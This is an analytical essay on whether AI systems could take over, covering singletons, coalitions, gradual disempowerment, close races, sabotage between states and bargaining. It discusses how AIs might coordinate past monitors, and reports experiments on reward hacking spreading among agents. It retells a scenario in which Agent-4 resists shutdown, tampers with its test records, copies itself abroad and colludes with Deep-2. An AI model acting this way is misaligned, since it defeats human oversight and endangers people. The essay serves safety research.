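An AI with loyal copies could largely avoid succession crises and slow communication anywhere on Earth, because these are limits of human rulers and old technology. It would still have to prevent, divide or defeat rival coalitions, which don't depend on human weaknesses in the same way. Other AIs in such a coalition might be much better allies than the princes who fought Napoleon.

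### Soulless despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that independent states, even though they go to war, are better than one power that has absorbed all the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush whatever was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. He also thought that differences of language and religion would keep peoples apart. He recommended a federation of free states instead of a single world power.

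Kant's warning that a world ruler would be a soulless despot is a reason to fear one, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, and it wouldn't deter a misaligned AI. His warning that the despotism would collapse is a real objection, and the Qin dynasty is a good example. According to the traditional account, heavy rain in 209 BC delayed several hundred conscripts on their way to a frontier post. The penalty for arriving late was death, so they decided they might as well rebel. Other revolts followed all over the country, and the dynasty fell within three years.

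The Qin emperor ruled through officials who were afraid to give him bad news. An AI would have known that rain had delayed the conscripts, and could have excused them or stopped them before they reached the next town. Better information would remove much of the reason harsh laws work less well far from the capital, though it wouldn't make people like the regime. Kant's prediction of collapse therefore rests mainly on human limits and slow communication.

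The political scientist Alexander Wendt came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He defined a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He argued that people and groups want others to recognize them as equals and will fight for it, while competition between states keeps making war more destructive. In his view, any arrangement that leaves some people unrecognized is unstable, so the world moves in stages from rival states to collective security and finally to a single state that recognizes everyone.

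Weapons that make war unbearable give states a reason to unite, but also the means to stay independent. North Korea has been much harder to coerce since it built nuclear weapons. Unification might also stop at collective security, with states that protect each other but keep their own armies.

Even if Wendt is right, his argument gives little support to the takeover account. The state he expects forms slowly and lasts because its citizens accept it. By his reasoning, a world empire won by conquest would be unstable because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition. That objection depends on a human motive, so it has no force if the AI left no humans alive. It has some force if the AI ruled over billions of people, but less if they had no realistic chance of winning or, as under a covert singleton, believed that they already governed themselves.

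### Running an economy and preventing challenges

Most of these arguments concern how well one agent could run the world. But a singleton only needs to be able to prevent threats and control the major features of its domain. It could collect a tax, keep the power to redraw borders, and leave nearly everything else to markets and local governments.

Human rulers have often worked this way. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants. They left most of the economy to merchants, landlords and farmers, and much of the country to Indian princes. Hayek's objection barely applies to a government like this, because it doesn't try to gather its subjects' knowledge. But Britain depended on a huge number of Indian soldiers, clerks and policemen, and its position weakened as more of them became unwilling to serve. An AI that used robots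 in these jobs would not have that weakness.

An AI that tried to manage an economy would have to deal with people who react to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes an imaginary evening in San Francisco when three AI booking systems reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. More generally, an AI learns from people's past behavior, but people change their behavior when the AI acts on what it has learned, and they have more reason to change the more it exploits a pattern.

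Trivedi and colleagues think that greater intelligence may make this worse. But they also observe that developers can update an AI in days, while organizations take months to adapt and laws can take years. A ruling AI might therefore keep up with people fairly easily, and have serious trouble only with other AIs that adapted as quickly. Courts and markets also work badly once people stop seeing them as legitimate. This would be a problem for an AI that needed willing workers, but not for one that no longer needed workers.

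If the AI killed everyone, its economy would be much simpler to run. Nobody would hide information from it or change their habits in response to its plans, and it would have no consumers to satisfy. It would still have to decide how to allocate materials such as steel, with imperfect forecasts and limited computing power. But an AI making paperclips could waste a third of its steel and still produce an enormous number of them.

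Preventing challenges involves far fewer decisions than planning an economy, but it leaves far less room for error. An AI that sets ten thousand prices wrongly causes some shortages and can correct the prices next week, but if it overlooks one laboratory, it may face another superintelligence. Suppose that 10,000 places in the world could build a rival, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so unnoticed. The AI then has about a 1% chance of facing a rival in any year, which is high for a ruler that plans to last for centuries. It could reduce the risk by closing most of those places, which would slow the economy but leave much less to watch. A ruler that cared more about staying in power than about growth would probably close them.

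## Whether disempowering humanity takes a single agent

A misaligned singleton that closed every laboratory able to build a rival would have taken humanity's future out of human hands. But people could also lose control to many AIs that never formed one agent, and a singleton could leave people in charge. All four combinations are possible:

| | Humanity keeps control | Humanity is disempowered |
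|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A democratic world republic that can defeat any rebellion but has to obey its voters | Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, which runs the factories and armies of both superpowers |
| No singleton | Today's world of 193 states | Companies run by different AIs use up the farmland and water, and no government can stop them |

A singleton is neither necessary nor sufficient for disempowerment. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself disempower anyone. People let software land planes and trade shares, but they can change the rules if they dislike the results. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it.

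*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024. AIs might actively exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only domination requires AIs to rule over people, and several AIs could do that together.

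### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage according to how many AIs would have to seek power, and whether they would have to work together:

| Kind of advantage | What must go wrong | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from other AIs | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
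| Coordination: a group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep AIs from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation: people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power at about the same time | They all do so, even without a common plan | Very difficult, because blocking communication is not enough |
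| Long-term correlation: the same, but over a long period | They all do so, and people fail to correct it | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

The risk of takeover depends heavily on how many AIs would have to take part. Suppose the world has ten powerful AIs, each with an independent 20% chance of wanting to take over. If any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one wants to is 89%. If all ten would have to take part, the chance that they all want to is about one in ten million. But if similar training gave all ten the same flaw, that chance could be close to 20%.

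AIs can carry out a correlated takeover without coordinating. In Carlsmith's example, an AI escapes from its developer and copies itself across servers in one country, and later another AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. Suppose people need a month to clean up after each escape and can handle three at a time. They could manage twelve escapes spread evenly over a year, but not twelve in one week. A long-term failure would look more like a growing backlog. If five AIs escaped every month and people could deal with only three, 120 would be at large after five years.

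A war or a natural disaster could make many AIs seek power at once, because each would have a better chance of success. One AI's open rebellion might also lead others to rebel. They might hope for a share of what it gained, or expect to be in a worse position if people defeated it. AIs could form a coalition this way without having planned one.

Humans already have advantages like these over each other. Nobody could conquer the world alone, but a country's soldiers could overthrow its government if they all agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort about such groups rests on people's good intentions and how much on other factors, which might not apply to AIs.

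### If only AIs can restrain AIs

Keeping any one AI from taking over might make it easier for several AIs to do so together. Carlsmith considers this argument:

1. At some point, people will build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AIs can keep it from being able to take over.
2. People will therefore have to rely on those other AIs to restrain it.
3. Together, all these AIs may have enough power to overcome everyone else.
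4. So they could take over if they coordinated.

He thinks the first step is likely if AI development continues unabated. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and fighting an AI-run army might take another AI-run army. But he isn't certain, because some of the work could go to software that doesn't pursue goals of its own, or to technology whose safety people can check for themselves. Restraining an AI would also be easier if defense were much easier than attack.

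Even if the first three steps are right, the AIs might not be in a position to take over, because they might be unable to coordinate. Ten generals may command more than enough troops to overthrow a government, but they will struggle to plan a coup if the government reads all their letters. Carlsmith thinks that blocking secret communication could be an important defense against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. Blocking it would be much harder among superintelligences working in settings that people don't understand, so he still expects some group of AIs to be in a position to take over eventually.

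### Would AIs with different owners act together?

Companies want their AIs to work for them, and have good reason to use other AIs to watch for disloyalty. A conspiracy across several companies would also require the AIs to trust each other, and whatever helps them do that tends to help their overseers detect the plot. If the AIs plot by email, a company can read the messages, or an employee can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. If they reveal their code to prove their intentions, as they might when making an explicit deal, people may be able to inspect it too.

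Each additional conspirator also raises the risk of exposure. If a plot needs twenty AIs, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one does.

This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would conspire while people can still monitor them. It is much weaker once AIs are smarter than the tools that monitor them, or if the monitoring AIs share the same flaws. Sotala, writing as xuenay, also doubted that people could protect themselves by playing AIs against each other. He thought superintelligences would be more likely to manipulate people, who might be harmed in conflicts between the AIs.

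Mutual monitoring may also fail if misconduct spreads by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a separate session of a model. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway.

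Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of the 30% it would otherwise have reached. But in a separate experiment where the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest AI that reports misconduct may therefore do so too late to stop others from joining in.

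These agents had no common plan, so the experiments are a small example of correlated misconduct. They also suggest that testing an AI alone may not reveal how it behaves in a group. But cheating on a faulty test is very far from seizing power. The agents were trying to finish an ordinary task, and many apparently took the "accepted" label as permission. Cheating gained them no money, weapons or computers. To take over, AIs would have to want power for some purpose beyond the task, and keep pursuing that power when people fought back.

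The habit also tended not to last. Fresh agents that took over with only an earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time if that agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen none. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used a single OpenAI model in 14 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so how far misconduct spreads may depend heavily on the model.

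### The colonial analogy

Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, expects that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. European powers were likewise arming against each other when they divided nearly all of Africa among themselves between about 1880 and 1914. Kokotajlo finds even less unity among earlier conquerors. Cortés invaded Mexico illegally, and a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought other Spaniards while conquering Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, took Malacca against the orders of a rival.

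Disease and local allies helped Cortés and Pizarro a great deal. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. Afonso needed neither disease nor civil war, but he took ports rather than whole empires. The local allies may be the most useful part of the analogy, since Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between humans, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

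Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, denies that he picked only the successes, but some expeditions were disasters. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

Rivalry between stronger countries can also help a weaker one. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. People also built today's AIs and can, at least to some extent, inspect their minds and switch them off, which the Aztecs couldn't do to the Spaniards. Colonial history therefore shows that competition between stronger parties is poor protection, but not that AIs would win.

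### Catastrophe without conquest

An AI could do terrible harm even if it had no chance of ruling. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses "major strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where catastrophic means serious damage on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths. An AI could have this advantage even if it would destroy itself along with civilization. It also wouldn't have to be a superintelligence, since great skill in biological warfare, hacking or manipulation might be enough if the world's defenses were weak.

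Such an AI might attack early to beat a rival, or to gain the freedom to act and protect itself from other AIs. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many fairly weak AIs attack even though each expects to fail. People contain them, but only after they cause catastrophic damage.

Humanity would still be in charge afterward, as it was after the Second World War. But Sotala warns that one catastrophe could weaken institutions and make the next harder to handle. If people had a 95% chance of containing each attack, they would have a 77% chance of containing five in a row. If the chance started at 95% but fell by five percentage points after each attack, they would have a 44% chance of containing all five.

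### Losing control without a takeover attempt

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with a failure in which no AI has to seek power. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they really care about, such as less crime. An automated police force might start by preventing crimes, then improve its numbers by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. People could correct the measure several times, but eventually the system would be too complex for them to fix without more AI, which would also pursue measurable goals.

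A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people might also be getting richer, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

Christiano's other version ends suddenly. Training might produce AIs that seek influence, and they would be hard to detect because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. Then a war or a cyberattack might cause so many automated systems to fail that people couldn't recover. The influence-seekers would then have more to gain from seizing power than from cooperating, which is what Carlsmith means by a short-term correlation advantage. Even without a visible disaster, military leaders might one day give an order and find that the automated forces ignored it.

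Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario called the "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for governments to follow. They sell people cheap goods for years, so nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

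Critch tells three versions of this story. The ending is the same whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and whether banks automate or are left behind, because competition favors whoever is faster. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. For the same reason, stopping one company might not help, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

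*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people. About 60% of American national income pays for human labor. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed human followers. If AIs did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the army, institutions could neglect people with much less harm to themselves. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens.

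Attempts to fix one institution could weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money even though it no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking share of economic power, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the world economy grows by 30% a year and people's income by 5%, then after twenty years people earn 2.7 times as much, but their share of world income has fallen from 100% to 1.4%.

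In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that people would keep most income because they would own the capital and could heavily tax any wages that AIs earned. He expects power to concentrate in a few humans, which would be bad for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, honest AIs could warn these people that they were about to lose control, and Davidson doubts they would keep competing until they lost it. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

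This objection depends on whom the AIs obey. A government's AIs might serve the state as an institution instead of the president, and refuse to let any one person redirect the state. Officials would then approve decisions they could not change.

Davidson also describes a scenario in which humanity could be disempowered by AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. About twenty companies compete for customers, who increasingly choose AIs that flatter them over ones that tell them the truth. People gradually accept that AIs spend resources on worthless goals of their own. Davidson doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long, though, because millions of them would be working on alignment. If they were good enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would again be AIs that seek power.

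A slow loss of control also leaves people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Without a singleton, no single agency could stop people from taking control back, so something else would have to make the loss permanent. In Critch's story, it is people's dependence on the companies. By the time people realize what the companies are doing, the companies are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Shutting them down would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who needs them to survive.

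## Superintelligences that arrive close together

The usual account of AI takeover assumes that one project finishes its takeoff before anyone else can interfere. In late 2026, several companies are close enough that two or more might take off at the same time.

### The gaps in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the firm's ranking with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and Kimi ranked fourth on the old version, so its position depends heavily on what the tests measure.

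According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that China's lag could reach nine months.

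The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these figures depend on how one defines a gap, because progress comes in jumps when companies release new models. Suppose the best American model scores 40 in January and a new one scores 50 in June. If a Chinese model scores 47 in September, the gap is eight months counting from the January model and three months counting from the June model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about four and a half months.

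Percentages can mislead too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record, but Kimi's score on the Artificial Analysis index is 28% below Claude's. The gap may also be larger in the skills that matter most in a conflict. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of an earlier model, Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

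If a takeoff lasted three months, a project seven months behind would start after the leader had finished, but the three leading American companies might all be in takeoff at once. China also has many more companies near the front. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Crippling one Chinese company would therefore not put the country out of the race.

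### Four possible results

| Result | How it could happen | Who rules afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins | It attacks before its rivals can defend themselves | The leader, as a singleton |
| Rivals balance each other | Each can defend itself, or weaker AIs unite against the strongest | Nobody, as long as the balance lasts |
| They fight | One side strikes first out of fear, or both expect to win | A weakened winner, or nobody |
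| They settle | They divide up resources and find a way to enforce the deal | Several AIs, or one agent they build together |

One outcome can lead to another. For example, two AIs might balance each other for a year, fight when one pulls ahead, and settle when neither can win.

### A race with four companies

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in early 2026, retells *AI 2027* with closer competition. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 a month behind OpenBrain, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. The other main change is that OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

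DeepCent catches up by stealing an earlier OpenBrain model, which it renames Deep-1. The American companies rush their models to market. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public is furious, and Congress makes the companies submit their best models for government testing. Elaris falls behind by keeping its AI's reasoning in readable text longer than its rivals do, but its next model, Elara-3, turns out mostly aligned.

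In September, Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned. It uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, which studies the copy for DeepCent, is also misaligned. The two AIs secretly join forces because either one, acting alone, would probably end up powerless against the United States. They spread copies of both throughout DeepCent's systems so that each depends on the other. Agent-4's ideas also make Deep-1 much smarter, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

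A whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4 in October. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the results are ambiguous, but the President has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down. DeepCent then decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 too, but Agent-4 secretly sends itself to servers around the world before DeepCent shuts them all down. China now leads the race, and the US government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

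In November, Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers to help dozens of governments, telling them that America wants to dominate them. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. Many governments let it aim their drones and missiles, and it hides back doors in other governments' military software. It also helps terrorist groups make viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They can't improve their odds by waiting, because America has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them.

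On December 4, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, partly because Elara-3 advises making a deal. The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, now have no world war to exploit, so they contact Elara-3 and propose dividing up space. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also decides what happens to Earth. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 is much more reluctant to risk one.

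The three AIs then design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Most governments think it will only enforce a treaty on AI. The treaty initially shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, but by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips. Humanity survives and eventually settles other galaxies under an American-led world government, but permanently loses three-quarters of space. If none of the three AIs can overrule Consensus-1, a race between several AIs has still ended in a singleton.

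### What the settlement depends on

Kokotajlo comments at the end of the scenario that the upheaval and the treaty that follows feel a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. Steven, the scenario's author, also thinks the deal could plausibly break down, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

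The settlement would be much worse for people if no aligned AI took part. Steven argues that having more companies raises both the chance that at least one succeeds at alignment and the chance that at least one fails. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 49% chance of at least one aligned AI and a 99% chance of at least one misaligned AI. Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

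Aligned and misaligned AIs also have different advantages. Elara-3 can truthfully tell people that they can trust it, and their support gives it more computing power. Agent-4 can break laws without asking anyone, and it benefits wherever attack is easier than defense. If viruses had been easy to spread and hard to stop, a few more months might have been enough for Agent-4 and Deep-2 to take over.

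The timing is just as important, because the AIs make their deal before any of them has a decisive advantage. If Elara-3 had become a superintelligence in November, it could have defeated the other two and kept all of space for humanity. The treaty also relies on data center inspection methods that people had started developing earlier. Without them, either side could have kept training a stronger AI in secret.

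### Compounding growth and coalitions

The AI researcher Beren Millidge describes two opposing forces that would operate if several AIs survived the first months. The first is compounding growth. A larger AI economy can build more factories and chips, which make it grow even faster. The leader might therefore overwhelm its rivals gradually, without a sudden breakthrough. An AI with loyal copies might keep this advantage for much longer than a human organization could.

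The second force is that the weaker AIs can see this coming and unite. Millidge compares them to people playing a strategy game such as Civilization. Against the computer, a player who gets ahead usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents see the danger and ally against the leader. In Millidge's experience, they usually end up in two large coalitions of nearly equal strength.

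Suppose one AI is twice as strong as each of its three rivals. It can beat any one of them, but together they are one and a half times as strong as it is. If the leader grows by 10% a month and its rivals by 5%, it will be stronger than all three combined in about nine months. If all four grow at the same rate, the coalition will stay stronger. The rivals therefore have limited time to act together only if being larger makes an AI grow faster.

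Millidge thinks a balance between several AIs is much more likely than a singleton in the medium term if no AI wins a decisive advantage early. States have often failed to unite against a conqueror, which gives some reason for doubt. But ancient kings communicated slowly and wanted many things besides power. AIs might be more like the players of a strategy game, who can talk instantly and mostly play to win. Even so, a leader with three rivals could offer one of them a large share of the world for changing sides, and the other two would then be too weak to stop it.

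### Less time to win

A close race also leaves an aspiring singleton less time to win before its rivals are strong enough to resist. A plan that takes four months could work with a six-month lead, but would be too slow with a one-month lead. Millidge considers a cyberattack the quickest method. The leader could delete its rivals' models or add small, hard-to-find errors to their code. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare, and winning political power would probably take years.

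Millidge therefore concludes that if a singleton would probably be bad, a company that is sure to lose the race can still do some good by staying close behind the winner. But racing takes time and money away from safety, so a second-placed company might prevent the leader's AI from taking over and then build a misaligned one itself.

Good defenses have a similar drawback. If companies protect their computers so well that a misaligned AI can't break in, an aligned AI can't break in to stop a misaligned one either.

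### How long an attack takes

In a draft paper called "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how many AIs would survive. They consider AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. In the simplest version there are two, and the first attacks as soon as it can while the second prepares a defense. A successful attack permanently disables the second AI, unless it has already finished its defense. Only one AI survives if:

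attack time < lag + defense time

The lag is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the lag, because both AIs have to go through it.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defense is ready with 12 days to spare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty of a few days in each number and find about a 0.3% chance that only one AI survives. With the same uncertainty, the chance rises to about 32% if the attack takes 20 days to prepare and about 68% if it takes 16. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, a single survivor is almost certain.

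They give some reasons to expect attacks to be quicker than defenses, at least at first. If a program has a hundred security flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker's flaw has a 99% chance of being one the defender hasn't fixed. But if the defender has enough time and computing power to find and fix all hundred, the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a later version of the model, the AIs weigh the possible results, and the first AI attacks if:

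chance of victory > (value of peace − value of failure) ÷ (value of victory − value of failure)

Suppose a superintelligence is deciding whether to attack a rival, and it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It should attack if its chance of victory is above 14%. If the rival would retaliate so severely that failure was worth 0, it would need a chance above 40%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that an AI would almost always attack unless failure would be much worse for it than peace.

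More rivals make an attack less attractive. If the AI has an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival, it has only a 33% chance of defeating all five. With failure worth 0, it would attack one rival but not five. It would also have to divide its resources between the attacks. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages an attack, because an AI that might be behind is less likely to win and has more reason to work on its own defense.

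Several superintelligences are more likely to survive if failed attacks leave the attacker worse off, the AIs don't know which of them is ahead, and software can find and fix its own security flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting AIs' resources and giving them goals that limited success can satisfy. Having more AI projects would help too, by shortening the lag between them, but would make it harder to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

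The model leaves out how far ahead the leader is. In the model, a completed defense works equally well against an AI twice as capable as the defender and one a thousand times as capable. In a fast takeoff, a lag of a month could produce a thousandfold gap. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if capability affected the chance of victory, the course of the takeoff would matter after all. They also assume that one round of attack and defense decides the result and that the AIs don't bargain. The model is more useful for showing which delays matter than for predicting how many AIs will survive.

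### Striking first

In this model, an AI that is behind rarely attacks, because the leader would probably strike it before it was ready. But governments already have missiles, hackers and spies, so they can attack a rival's AI before finishing their own superintelligence. They might attack during its takeoff, while it still depends on a few data centers.

Fear alone could start such a war, even between sides that both prefer peace. Suppose each side values peace at 100, striking first at 70 and being struck first at 0. Each should wait if it thinks the other is less than 30% likely to attack. A false report that raises one side's estimate to 35% is enough to make it strike. If the other side learns of the report, it has reason to strike before that happens.

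The same fear can make countries take more risks with their own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. The result depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control of the AI would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build a superintelligence.

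When the countries are nearly equal and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption". If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the trailing country uses the chance to catch up. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause more likely.

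A close race could therefore make it harder for any one AI to win, but also make it more likely that people lose control of one. Millidge's advice to stay close to the leader makes sense only if the first effect outweighs the second.

### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope that fear of attack could prevent a takeover instead of starting a war, because a country that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

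The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training runs. If that failed, a rival could openly hack the power stations that supply a data center, or bomb the data center itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because large data centers are vulnerable and major powers have the means to attack them. To keep it stable, they want countries to make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals check what they are doing.

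This has been compared with earlier plans to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program, but they didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that governments seriously consider preventive attacks but may not go through with them.

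AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that countries can't watch each other's progress as closely as MAIM requires. A missile test is hard to hide, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is a real bid for superintelligence. If spies identify 90% of the real bids but flag 5% of the harmless projects, 73% of their alarms will be false. A country that acted on every alarm would attack many harmless projects, while one that waited for proof might act too late.

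MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time to prevent superintelligence. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time. If it lasts six weeks, and a rival needs four weeks to confirm the takeoff and another four to organize an attack, the attack comes two weeks too late. The rival would have to act on much earlier signs, which are harder to interpret.

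*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM published by AI Frontiers, replies that countries will still have a strong reason to threaten sabotage, because a country with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. This explains why a rival would want to attack, but not how it would know when to do so. The rival would also need to know where the AI was. Bombing OpenBrain's data centers in November would not have stopped Agent-4, which by then was running in a dozen other countries.

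## Bargains and mergers between superintelligences

A superintelligence that has copied itself around the world is hard to destroy, and a rival that tries will ruin some of what they are fighting over. Both may therefore prefer a deal. If they make the deal binding by building an agent that neither can overrule, that agent may become a singleton, even though neither of them could have become one alone.

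### What both sides save by not fighting

Wars cost both sides something, so two countries that knew how a war would end could agree on that result beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they so often fail to. In his model, A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of whatever is at stake. Both sides prefer a peaceful split to fighting if A's share is between:

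*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

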